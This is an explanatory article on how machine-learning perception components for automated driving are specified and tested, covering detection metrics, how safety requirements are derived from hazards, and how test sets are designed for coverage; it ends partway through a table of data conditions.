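# Requirements Analysis and Human-Labelled Test Sets in the Safety Validation of Machine Learning Components for Driving

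## Learned driving components and how they are tested

A machine learning component is a part of a driving system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. A typical example is the detector that finds pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs in camera images. A manufacturer has to argue that such a component is safe enough before putting it on the road, and much of the evidence comes from a test. Engineers run the component on recorded driving situations that were not used in its training, and compare the output with answers that people have marked as correct. The recordings and answers together make up the test set. How strongly a good score supports the safety argument depends on what the test set contains, how people produced the answers and where the pass mark came from.

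### From a camera frame to the brakes

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software, divides automated driving into four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a car with a forward-facing camera. The camera records a high-definition frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels with three colour values each, a little over six million numbers. Software evens out the brightness, removes sensor noise and shrinks the image to the detector's input size.

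Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe the detector's work as two steps. The detector first places a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object and outputs the corner coordinates. It then assigns each box a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian". Some detectors produce boxes and classes in a single pass, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes as putting speed before accuracy. For each frame, the detector outputs a short list of boxes and their classes, usually with a confidence score for each.

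A list of boxes from one frame gives little basis for deciding whether to brake. A tracking module links the boxes across frames, so that a pedestrian seen at the kerb and then half a step into the road is treated as the same person. In the design that Paterson and colleagues use, the detections feed an object database, which also receives data from other sensors. The database holds an estimated position and path for every object. A prediction module extends each path a few seconds into the future. The planning module computes a trajectory for the car, and if the pedestrian's predicted path crosses it, the new trajectory has to slow or stop the car in time. The control module turns that trajectory into a command to the brakes.

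An error in one component affects the components after it. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the tracker has nothing to link and the planner computes a path as if the road were empty. If the detector reports a pedestrian where there is none, the car may brake hard and the driver behind may run into it. A miss in a single frame is often harmless because the system can still detect the person in other frames. A run of misses is dangerous when it fills the seconds in which the car could still stop. It therefore matters whether a tester counts frames or encounters, where an encounter is one meeting with one object or event, however many frames record it.

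Some current cars have no separate detector that engineers can test on its own. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces the industry's move towards end-to-end models, in which one jointly trained network turns sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. Tesla made the change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Stratil and colleagues note that end-to-end models lack explicit perception outputs and are harder to validate. If a model predicts no boxes, engineers cannot compare its output with the boxes that people drew.

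*Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes the large driving model developed by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The model still outputs objects and road elements, partly so that other software can check them while the car drives. Waymo (2026) also describes a separate onboard layer that monitors every trajectory the model proposes. Engineers can still test components of such a system against labelled boxes, but if a network goes straight from pixels to steering, they have to test the driving itself.

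### Learning from labelled examples

Developers train a detector by supervised learning. They collect images, and people record the right answer for each one, here a box around every pedestrian together with the class. That recorded answer is the label. With *x* for an image and *y* for its label, the training data are *n* pairs:

(*x*₁, *y*₁), (*x*₂, *y*₂), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ)

Paterson and colleagues give the usual formulation, in which an unknown function *f* links every image to its correct label and training is the search for a function *h* that approximates *f*. A loss function measures how far the output of *h* is from the labels. The training algorithm reduces this loss by adjusting the detector's parameters, often many millions of them, in small steps, without anyone entering rules about legs or coats.

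A trained network should generalise, meaning perform well on images outside its training data. A low loss on the training images is weak evidence of this. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, note that deep networks easily fit even random labels, which contain nothing to learn. Developers can measure generalisation only on data they have kept out of training. Paterson and colleagues call for three separate sets: development data for building the model, internal test data for comparing candidate models, and a test set withheld from the developers.

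### Why examples stand in for a specification

The specification of a conventional component states what it must do, such as lock a car's doors once the speed exceeds 10 km/h. A tester can set the speed to 9, 10 and 11 km/h, knowing beforehand what the locks should do, and a colleague can read the code to check that the comparison is the right way round. This practice of checking software against a specification underlies ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's standard for hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems.

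In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) checked each of ISO 26262's software requirements to see whether it still works for a learned component. The first problem is the specification, because a term like "pedestrian" is hard to define. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, connected in the right way, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule excludes a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is behind a street sign. A rule that pedestrians are less than eight feet tall includes nearly everyone, but it also includes dogs and litter bins. Such definitions also depend on other words, such as "leg" and "torso", that are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian".

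Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the standard's recommended methods remain usable, giving more weight to those it highly recommends. When people can read the implementation but have no specification, about half of the testing methods remain usable, as do about half of the other verification methods, such as inspection. When a specification exists but nobody can interpret the implementation, 97 percent of the testing methods remain usable, compared with 26 percent of the others. A neural network for pedestrian detection lacks both a specification and an interpretable implementation, a combination they did not score. The figures help to explain why validation relies so heavily on testing, which requires an expected answer for each input but no understanding of how the component works.

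Annotators decide what counts as a pedestrian when they label images. If an annotator draws a pedestrian box around a man in a wheelchair, he counts as a pedestrian in that image, even though no general rule covers the case. Paterson and colleagues describe machine learning development as replacing detailed specifications with representative data, and Kuwajima and colleagues would treat the test data as the requirements specification.

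Labelled images only partly replace a written specification. A written rule covers every input that falls under it, possibly infinitely many, while ten thousand labelled images give the correct output for only those images. For this reason, Salay and Czarnecki reject the training set as a substitute for a specification. Such a set is always incomplete, may not represent the inputs the component will meet, and tends to contain few of the situations that matter most for safety. A test set is also finite, so passing it does not establish how the detector will behave on other inputs.

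They advise developers to specify as much of the required behaviour as they can. For instance, moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right in an image should not change the classification, and engineers can check this on any image without a new label. Where a full specification is possible, they recommend programming the function without machine learning. Developers can do this for "detect obstacles within 10 metres", using suitable sensors and signal processing, but they cannot fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres".

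### Scoring a detector

A detector's boxes almost never coincide exactly with the labelled ones, so testers need a rule for what counts as a match. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If a labelled pedestrian box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size lies 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, which gives 0.6. Testers choose a threshold beforehand, often 0.5, at which the prediction in this example would count as a detection.

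Suppose the test images contain 200 labelled pedestrians and the detector outputs 190 pedestrian boxes, 180 of which match a label.

- Recall is the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector found: 180 / 200 = 0.90. The other 20 are missed detections.
- Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a label: 180 / 190 ≈ 0.95. The other 10 are false detections.

The overlap threshold affects both numbers. If the testers had required an overlap of 0.7, the shifted box would have failed, adding one missed detection and one false detection with no change in the detector's output. Developers can also change both numbers by setting the minimum confidence score at which the system acts on a box. A higher minimum reduces false detections but increases missed ones.

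Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision in their worked example of a stop-sign detector. Average precision condenses the precision at all levels of recall into one number for one class of object, and the mean is taken over the classes. The result is useful for ranking detectors but is a coarse measure of safety, because missing a pedestrian and detecting one that isn't there lead to different accidents, and two detectors with the same average can make the two errors in different proportions. Paterson and colleagues caution that a single value rarely suffices as a safety threshold.

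Intersection over union also does not measure distance on the road, because it is a ratio of areas in the image. A sideways error of ten pixels corresponds to about ten times as many centimetres for a pedestrian 80 metres away as for one 8 metres away. The ratios also do not show how varied the evidence is. The 200 labels could belong to 200 people, or to one person filmed for about seven seconds at 30 frames a second.

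### Hazards, conditions and the safety case

A detector can miss a pedestrian even when nothing in the car is broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards like this, which result from gaps in the specification or limits in performance rather than from faults. One example in the standard is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for vehicle systems that use AI, especially machine learning.

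Safety claims about a driving system hold only within its operational design domain, the stated set of roads, weather, speeds, traffic and other conditions in which the developers intend it to drive. For example, a shuttle whose domain is dry city streets in daylight needs no evidence of how its detector performs in snow, provided that something reliably takes it out of service when snow falls.

A scenario is a described course of events on the road, with its participants and conditions. For example, a child runs out from behind a parked van at dusk while the car approaches at 30 km/h. ISO describes a scenario as a series of scenes, which are snapshots of the surroundings, linked by actions and events. A labelled image captures at most one scene, so a test on separate images can leave out the timing that makes a scenario dangerous.

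In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways in which the vehicle's behaviour could cause harm, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and assess the risk of each. They then set safety goals for the vehicle and refine these step by step into requirements on its parts, down to the detector. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis to the older standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a proposal for validating such systems, objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been broken down into measurable targets for the AI component. According to the proposal, no such breakdown is available for cars that drive themselves while a person stays ready to take over.

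A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on something that can be checked, such as a test result or a record of how people made the labels. Paterson and colleagues developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method for building safety cases for learned components. Regulators now ask for safety cases too. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a safety-case approach as the core of the regulation.

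### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a component meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that the system is safe enough for its intended use. If a detector is required to have a recall of 0.95 for pedestrians within 50 metres, engineers verify it by measuring its recall on the test set. Validation covers whether 0.95 is enough, whether 50 metres leaves room to brake on a wet road, and whether the test images resemble the streets where the car will drive. A detector can pass verification by a wide margin and still be unsafe if the requirement was too weak.

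Machine learning engineers use "validation" differently. Their "validation data" is the data they use to compare settings and decide when to stop training. Paterson and colleagues therefore count it as development data and call the held-back test set "verification data". So if a detector reportedly reached 96 percent "on the validation set", its developers may have consulted those images dozens of times while improving it. A safety assessor who treated that figure as an independent test result would give it far too much weight.

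## Deriving measurable requirements from hazards

A required recall of 0.95 is only as sound as its derivation. The derivation starts with a hazard, such as a car driving through a stop sign, and a judgement about how often it can be allowed to happen. Engineers then convert this acceptable rate on the road into a threshold they can check on labelled images. Paterson and colleagues work through such a derivation for a stop-sign detector as part of AMLAS.

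### From missed stop signs to detector thresholds

The engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparing it with a careful and competent human driver, and estimate how many it will meet in that distance. Dividing the first number by the second gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Paterson and colleagues give no figures here, but if the limit is one missed sign per 1,000 miles and the car meets 100 signs over that distance on country roads, it must miss no more than 1 in 100. In a town where it meets 1,000 signs over the same distance, it must miss no more than 1 in 1,000, so a detector that is good enough for country roads can be inadequate there.

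*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), where MTBF stands for mean time between failures, derives a tolerable rate of missed objects in highway driving from a failure rate comparable to that of human drivers. Because not every miss leads to an accident, the calculation uses recorded traffic to estimate how often a miss would be dangerous. It assumes that misses are equally likely at every speed, which may not hold in practice.

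The next step in the stop-sign example concerns frames. The camera records each sign many times, so engineers use the frame rate and the rule by which the software accepts a sign as real to work out how many frames the detector has to get right. They also work out how far away it must see the sign for the car to stop without harsh braking, given the highest speed and the worst road surface. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

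- The detector finds any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a stop sign on the planned route where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
- The detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

They then translate all three into one requirement, that the trained model achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including across a table of conditions such as rain, fog and glare. They do not show the arithmetic behind the individual numbers, but simple calculations indicate what the numbers would mean on the road.

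A car that reacts after one second and then brakes at 3 m/s² can stop within 80 metres from about 69 km/h. If a slippery road halves the deceleration, this speed falls to about 50 km/h. The 80 metres is therefore reasonable for a town but too short for a fast rural road in winter.

The 95% threshold also gives too much weight to easy frames. A car that brakes steadily to a halt over 80 metres spends only 29% of the time in the first 40 metres, so most frames show the sign from close up. A detector could miss the sign in 17% of the frames from the first 40 metres, find it in every later frame, and still reach 95%. The distant frames matter most for stopping in time, so it would be safer to set a separate threshold for each range of distances.

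At 30 frames a second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour, so a false detection rate of 1% per frame produces 1,080 false detections an hour. The car would be undrivable unless later software discarded brief detections. If false detections were independent and the software required three in a row, it would accept a false stop sign about once every ten hours. But the detector may mistake an advertising board for a stop sign in every frame, and requiring three in a row would not remove that error.

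The position requirement exists because some signs apply to other traffic. A stop sign on a motorway exit does not apply to cars on the main carriageway, and a car on the main carriageway that stops for it may cause a collision. An error of 1.2 metres, about a third of the width of a US highway lane, is probably small enough to tell the two roads apart in most places, but less so where they run close together.

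### Frame rates and encounter rates

The first requirement has a more serious weakness, which is that it counts frames although the hazard is a missed sign. Suppose the software looks at 12 frames of each sign and accepts the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses this rule for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The software then overlooks a sign when the detector misses it in 7 or more frames. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one frame and misses are independent, the probability of overlooking a sign is

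P = Σ C(12, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 7, 8, …, 12,

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 12. For *p* = 0.05 this is about 0.0000005, or one sign in two million. But a 5% miss rate can also arise in another way. The detector may find 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never see the twentieth, perhaps because it is faded or half covered by a branch.

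| | Misses spread at random | One sign in twenty never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames missed | 5% | 5% |
| Signs overlooked | about 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Average distance between overlooked signs, at 100 signs per 1,000 miles | about 20 million miles | 200 miles |

Both detectors meet the 95% requirement, and a test report that gives only the frame rate cannot distinguish them.

Real detectors lie somewhere between the two columns. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a detector that misses a sign in one frame is likely to miss it in the next, as Pai acknowledges. The aircraft system may overlook a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Under the formula, that limit allows a miss rate of about 0.124 per frame, which Pai tightens to 0.1 for safety. Pai defends the formula on the grounds that it only sets the requirement. Engineers must then verify the detector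 on real image sequences without assuming independence.

That defence works only if they also count whole signs. A detector that misses every frame of one sign in ten has a frame miss rate of 0.1, so it meets the frame requirement, but it misses whole signs 500 times as often as the limit allows. Pai's list includes a separate requirement on whole signs, which such a detector would fail.

Simulations also suggest that the timing of missed detections matters more than their number. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports tests in which a simulated car followed another vehicle while the experimenters varied the detection errors. The share of runs without a collision rose until the detection rate reached about 75%, then levelled off. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect, and with short gaps the car could avoid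 a collision even at a low detection rate. The 75% figure applies to this simulated task and does not establish a safe threshold for other tasks.

Engineers can write requirements that span several frames. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a formal language for writing them. One example requires that any car driving towards the test vehicle in the current frame also appear in the previous frame. A program can check this rule and flag any oncoming car that is missing from the previous frame.

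Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, go further and ask which sequences of errors would cause a crash in which situation. For example, a car waiting to turn left may pull out if the detector misses an oncoming vehicle for several frames. Engineers first set limits on how often the situation arises, how often the error sequence occurs, and how often the combination ends in a crash. They then derive limits for single frames, such as a maximum rate of missed vehicles within 20 metres. This method makes the link between single-frame errors and crashes explicit, but it takes a lot of analysis and experiment, and it sets no limit on dangerous sequences that the engineers overlook.

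### Replacing three requirements with one average

With stop signs as the only class of object, the mean average precision is simply the average precision for stop signs. Consider two detectors that both score exactly the required 0.90:

- Detector A finds 90% of the labelled signs without a single false detection, and never finds the other 10%.
- Detector B finds every sign, but at every confidence setting one in ten of its boxes is false.

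Detector A passes the test although it misses twice as many signs as the first requirement allows. Whether detector B meets the limit on false detections depends on the test images. Suppose the test set has 1,000 frames with one sign each. Detector B finds all 1,000 signs but also produces about 111 false boxes, each in a different frame without signs. If the test set has 1,000 frames without signs, the false detection rate is 11%, far above the limit of 1%. If it has 20,000, the rate is 0.6%, which is within the limit. The average precision is 0.90 in both cases.

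The score is even less informative about position. Suppose a predicted box lies inside the labelled one and is 10% too narrow and 10% too short. Its intersection over union is 0.81, which most tests would count as a good match. But if the car estimates distance from the apparent size of the sign, it will place a sign 80 metres away at about 89 metres, an error more than seven times the permitted 1.2 metres.

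Paterson and colleagues ask developers to justify the threshold by showing that an overlap poor enough to violate the average precision requirement also violates the distance requirement. This would establish that a detector with accurate positions passes the average precision test, but the safety case needs the converse, that a detector that passes the test has accurate positions. It seems better to keep all three requirements and test each separately.

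*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey of methods for deriving such requirements, points out that a detector's recall does not directly determine whether it operates safely. The consequences of a miss depend on the situation. For instance, missing a speed limit sign is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one.

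### Thresholds taken from human vision

Another way to set a threshold is to measure what people can do. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to an image does not affect a person's judgement, it should not affect the detector's either. They turn this into two requirements: accuracy must be no lower on altered images than on the originals, and the detector's answers must stay the same when an image is altered, even if they were wrong to begin with. Engineers can test the second requirement without labels.

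To find out how much change people tolerate, the experimenters showed images to about 2,000 participants recruited online. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then said whether it contained a car. Some of the images had been altered in one of eight ways, such as added frost, blur or noise, or a change in brightness. The experimenters measured the visible change on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for the point at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost on ordinary photographs, this happened at 0.84. The first requirement for frost is therefore that a model's accuracy must not fall for any visible change up to 0.84.

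Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some shortfalls were small. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.5% to 99.1% when they added noise, a drop smaller than its standard deviation. ResNet50 still failed because the method requires strong evidence that accuracy has not fallen at all. Other shortfalls were larger, and one model lost eight percentage points when the contrast changed.

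This approach gives engineers a reason for a threshold they would otherwise have to guess, but it has several gaps. The requirement is relative, so a model that is usually wrong on clear images passes if it is equally wrong on frosty ones. The paper illustrates this with a model that passes despite recognising only a third of the cars. The thresholds also depend on the images. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.61 on very small, blurry ones, so engineers would have to repeat the experiment for their own camera. Finally, the participants glanced at still images and said "car" or "not car", which is much easier than locating a pedestrian in traffic.

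A standard based on human performance also sets no requirement where people fail. If a driver cannot see a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, the standard does not require the detector to find them either, although the pedestrian is in just as much danger. Engineers still need to derive a requirement from the hazard for such cases.

### A requirement that the data could not test

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start from the rule that a self-driving car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. They assume the car drives in Britain in daylight at up to 60 km/h. They require the detector to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away, to detect each one in at least four out of five frames, and to place them within 50 centimetres of their actual position.

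The study gives a reason for each number. According to the study, the car needs 50 metres to stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road, slowing by about 20 km/h each second. But braking at that rate takes three seconds and only 25 metres. The other 25 metres would cover a delay of 1.5 seconds before the brakes act. That is a sensible allowance, but the study does not mention it. An assessor needs to know about it because a slower computer would use up part of that distance.

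The requirement lets the detector miss a pedestrian in one frame out of five because the software that receives the detections ignores changes lasting a single frame. But it does not specify the number of frames over which to count misses. If the limit applies to every five consecutive frames, the detector can never miss a pedestrian twice in a row. At 60 km/h and 30 frames a second, a 50-metre approach lasts 90 frames. If the limit applies to the whole approach, the detector may miss the pedestrian for 18 frames in a row, during which the car travels 10 metres.

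Gauerhof and colleagues then checked whether JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, could support these requirements, and found that it could not. The videos come from North America and Eastern Europe and lack some British types of crossing. They contain no fog and no people running or carrying umbrellas. Most of the pedestrians are close to the car, so the videos provide little evidence about detection at 50 metres, the distance at which the car has to decide whether to stop.

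The detector they trained on these videos did worst on pedestrians who appeared small in the image. Its miss rate, averaged over settings that ranged from few false detections per image to many, was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Distant pedestrians look small, so the detector was weakest where early detection matters most. The limit of one frame in five was the requirement closest to the hazard and the only one without any evidence. The team could not test it because they had no software that could evaluate the detector on sequences.

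The study by Gauerhof and colleagues shows how a requirement can reveal gaps in a data set before anyone relies on a test score. Salay and colleagues find the example compelling but object that it offers no general method for deriving the detector's numerical requirements from the rule about the car. Gauerhof and colleagues justify each number with a separate engineering judgement, so a team working on cyclists or lane markings would have to start again.

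### Carrying a failure rate down to a lane detector

Under AMLAS, engineers derive requirements for the model from those for the vehicle, but the guidance gives little detail on how. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few concrete solutions elsewhere in the literature. They suggest that each step should come with a written argument for why meeting the lower-level requirement is enough to meet the higher-level one.

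Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, attempt this for a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. The chain has four levels:

1. The car leaves its safe area with a probability of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour, or once in 100 million hours.
2. The estimate of the car's sideways position is never wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, except with a probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
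3. The lane detector, which supplies that estimate, has its own limits on position errors, false markings, missed markings and the number of consecutive frames without a detection.
4. The trained model reaches an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

The second level avoids the weakness of the stop-sign example because it limits how long an error may last. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane is 3.7 metres wide, which leaves 0.95 metres on each side of a centred car. A car that starts well centred therefore stays inside the lane with an error of 0.66 metres.

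The step from the third level to the fourth is much weaker. To allow for errors that persist from frame to frame, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the probability of failure grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame. From this they conclude that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then lower the requirement to 0.889, citing other safeguards in the system and the results of offline validation. This roughly quadruples the permitted error rate, from 2.7% to 11.1%, and they do not calculate how much of the increase the other safeguards compensate for. They return to the 2.7% when they derive the figures for recall and precision.

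A further requirement limits the mean squared error of the detected lane positions to 0.66 metres. Squared errors are measured in square metres, and a mean of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres allowed higher up the chain. A mean would also permit a few very large errors among many small ones. The paper leaves the full derivations to later work, which may resolve some of this. The published chain makes it easier to find where the argument breaks than a bare threshold would, but it does not justify an accuracy of 0.889 from the vehicle's target of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

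### Refining requirements through scenarios

Engineers in industry also find these derivations hard. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies in seven group sessions between December 2021 and April 2022. Participants in every session, 17 of the 19 in total, discussed breaking requirements down into smaller ones. One participant could usually work out roughly what accuracy a function needed, but not how precise the labels had to be to achieve it. This participant said that with so many translations between teams, "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". Another asked whether a recall of 100% would be good enough if precision were only 50%.

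The researchers recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through their own contacts, so the counts do not show how common these problems are worldwide. Still, the difficulties are much like those in the worked examples. One participant described dividing a requirement among several sensors and algorithms so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. This reasoning again depends on their errors being independent, because a second camera adds little protection if fog blinds both at once.

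Teams also struggle in practice to fix a threshold in advance. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) cites a survey of developers in which the main concern was that nobody can estimate beforehand how accurate a model will be. A team may derive a recall of 0.99 from the hazard and discover months later that no model it can train exceeds 0.96.

Many of the practitioners respond by starting with rough requirements and refining them as they go. They run the system through scenarios in simulation or on the road, and use what they observe to specify more precisely how it should behave. *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, the longer account of the interviews by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, compares this to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. Suppose a passing lorry hides a stop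 sign for two seconds and the simulated car fails to stop, although the detector found the sign in 95% of frames over the whole test. The engineers now know that they need a limit on the longest gap in detection, which they might never have thought of without the test.

This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can write down all the requirements at the start. Teams still need to derive requirements from hazards, because they can find only the problems their scenarios contain. One practitioner asked how a team could know it had covered enough variety among children, and others said data on rare and dangerous events was especially hard to collect.

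Refinement can also weaken a requirement without justification. A team that cannot reach 0.99 may lower the requirement to 0.96. This is legitimate if the new number still follows from the hazard, for instance because the team has added a radar that detects the same objects and has shown how many of the camera's misses it catches. If the only reason for the change is that the model scored 0.96, the requirement is based on the model's performance and can no longer be used to test it.

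One check that Paterson and colleagues suggest for a set of requirements is to simulate a system that meets them and observe what happens in a range of scenarios. Engineers can do this without a trained detector, because they can generate the errors themselves. For the stop signs, they could run the simulation once with 5% of frames missed at random and once with every twentieth sign invisible to the car. In the second run, the car would drive past the invisible signs without stopping while still meeting the 95% requirement, so the engineers would know that they had to add a limit on whole signs missed.

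## Specifying the test set and measuring its coverage

Engineers who set a detection threshold of 95% also need to specify the test set, because a detector's score depends heavily on the mix of images. The same detector might find 97% of pedestrians on sunny streets and 80% in rain at night. Kuwajima and colleagues propose that the developer and customer agree on the mix at the start of development, as part of the requirements.

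Usually, developers collect one large pool of recordings and split it into training and test data. The two parts resemble each other, but nobody has established how closely either resembles the roads where the car will drive. Under the proposal, engineers first write down how common each condition is in the intended environment and then collect test images in those proportions. They also set error limits for each condition cell, meaning one combination of conditions, such as rain at night. Kuwajima and colleagues give illustrative figures for a component that distinguishes pedestrians from vehicles:

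| Condition cell | Share of test set | Pedestrians it may mistake for vehicles | Vehicles it may mistake for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Fine night | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 15% | 15% |

The limit for pedestrians is stricter by day because they are common on fine days, and the limit for vehicles is stricter at night because vehicles are common on rainy nights.

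Separate limits prevent good results in one cell from hiding bad results in another. If pedestrians appear in the four cells in the proportions shown, the limits allow errors on 12% of them overall. A component that misclassifies 8% of pedestrians by day and 18% at night also averages 12%, but it exceeds the limits in both night cells.

The example is incomplete as a safety specification because it has no entry for a pedestrian whom the component misses entirely, which is the most dangerous error. The looser limit at night is also questionable. Fewer pedestrians may mean fewer accidents in total, but each pedestrian runs a higher risk.

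### Listing the conditions

A test set for a real car needs to cover many more conditions than two kinds of weather and two times of day. Engineers can start from a published taxonomy. The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) has one that groups conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). A companion standard, ISO 34504 (2024), lists tags for marking the conditions in each scenario.

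In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022), Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues treat each attribute of the operational design domain as a dimension along which the data must vary. They warn that a valid test could need millions of samples in the worst case. Engineers also have to decide how finely to divide each attribute. One team may record rain as "yes" or "no", while another distinguishes four intensities. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) describes the step from a taxonomy to concrete test cases as unstructured.

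The camera's position also matters, because a camera behind the windscreen of a bus records pedestrians from a different angle than one in a car. A test set recorded from cars may therefore be a poor guide to how the detector performs on a bus. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which sets out a process for designing urban data sets, treats the sensor configuration as part of a data set's description.

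Road taxonomies cover streets and weather better than they cover the things that spoil a camera image. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger built CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of such problems. They adapted the hazard and operability study, a method from the process industry for finding how a plant could deviate from its design. They divided the path of visual information into five locations: light sources, the medium light travels through, objects, the observer (here the camera) and the algorithm. For each location they listed parameters, such as texture, position and reflectance for objects. They then combined the parameters with guide words, short prompts such as "no" or "less", and wrote down what each combination could mean and what hazard might follow. For instance, "no" and "texture" might mean the blank side of a white lorry, which gives an algorithm few features to work with.

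Nine computer vision experts spent a year on this analysis and produced over 900 entries. Kuwajima and colleagues reported 1,469 entries in 2019. Each entry stands for a class of images, such as images with glare, and testers pick a few representatives of each. They cannot test every image, because the number of possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels has more than 739,000 digits. Zendel and colleagues suggest that testers could select the right 100 kilometres of driving instead of covering a million, but they offer no evidence that 100 kilometres would be enough. Counting the entries that a test set covers also does not measure how often those problems occur on the road or how much harm they would cause.

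Engineers can use accident records to find conditions in which people have been hurt. In 2007, Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa sorted US crashes into 37 types of pre-crash scenario for the US Department of Transportation, and engineers can check a test set against such a list. But these crashes involved human drivers, who seldom brake hard because they mistake a shadow for an obstacle. Camera-based systems do make this error, and crash records are of little help in testing for it.

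Specialists can add details that general lists lack. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) includes a list of conditions for recognising railway signals. The list includes things that can hide a signal, such as birds, dirt on the windscreen, plastic bags and flying tarpaulins.

### Data requirements for the stop-sign detector

With a list of conditions, engineers can write requirements for the data. In AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues group these requirements under four properties. Relevance means that the data match the car's equipment and environment. Accuracy means that errors from recording, processing and labelling stay within acceptable limits. Balance means that each class of object has enough samples, and completeness means that the data contain the listed conditions for every class. They give five example requirements for the stop-sign detector:

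- The images are sufficiently representative of those from the camera on the vehicle (relevance).
- All road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads (relevance).
- Each bounding box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it (accuracy).
- Every road sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples (balance).
- The data include each viable combination of the listed conditions (completeness).

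Paterson and colleagues also sketch the evidence a team might offer for each requirement, and some of it is weak. In their example, the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not apply in the UK. Removing them satisfies the wording of the second requirement, but Germans drive on the right, so most of the remaining signs stand on the opposite side of the road from British ones.

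The data also contain too few signs warning of particular kinds of wildlife, so the team merges these into one class. This balances the classes, but the test can no longer show whether the detector confuses one wildlife sign with another. To meet the completeness requirement, the team adds synthetic images with heavy rain because the data contain too few. This fixes the shortage of one condition, but the requirement concerns combinations of conditions.

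The number of combinations grows quickly. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions:

| Condition | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
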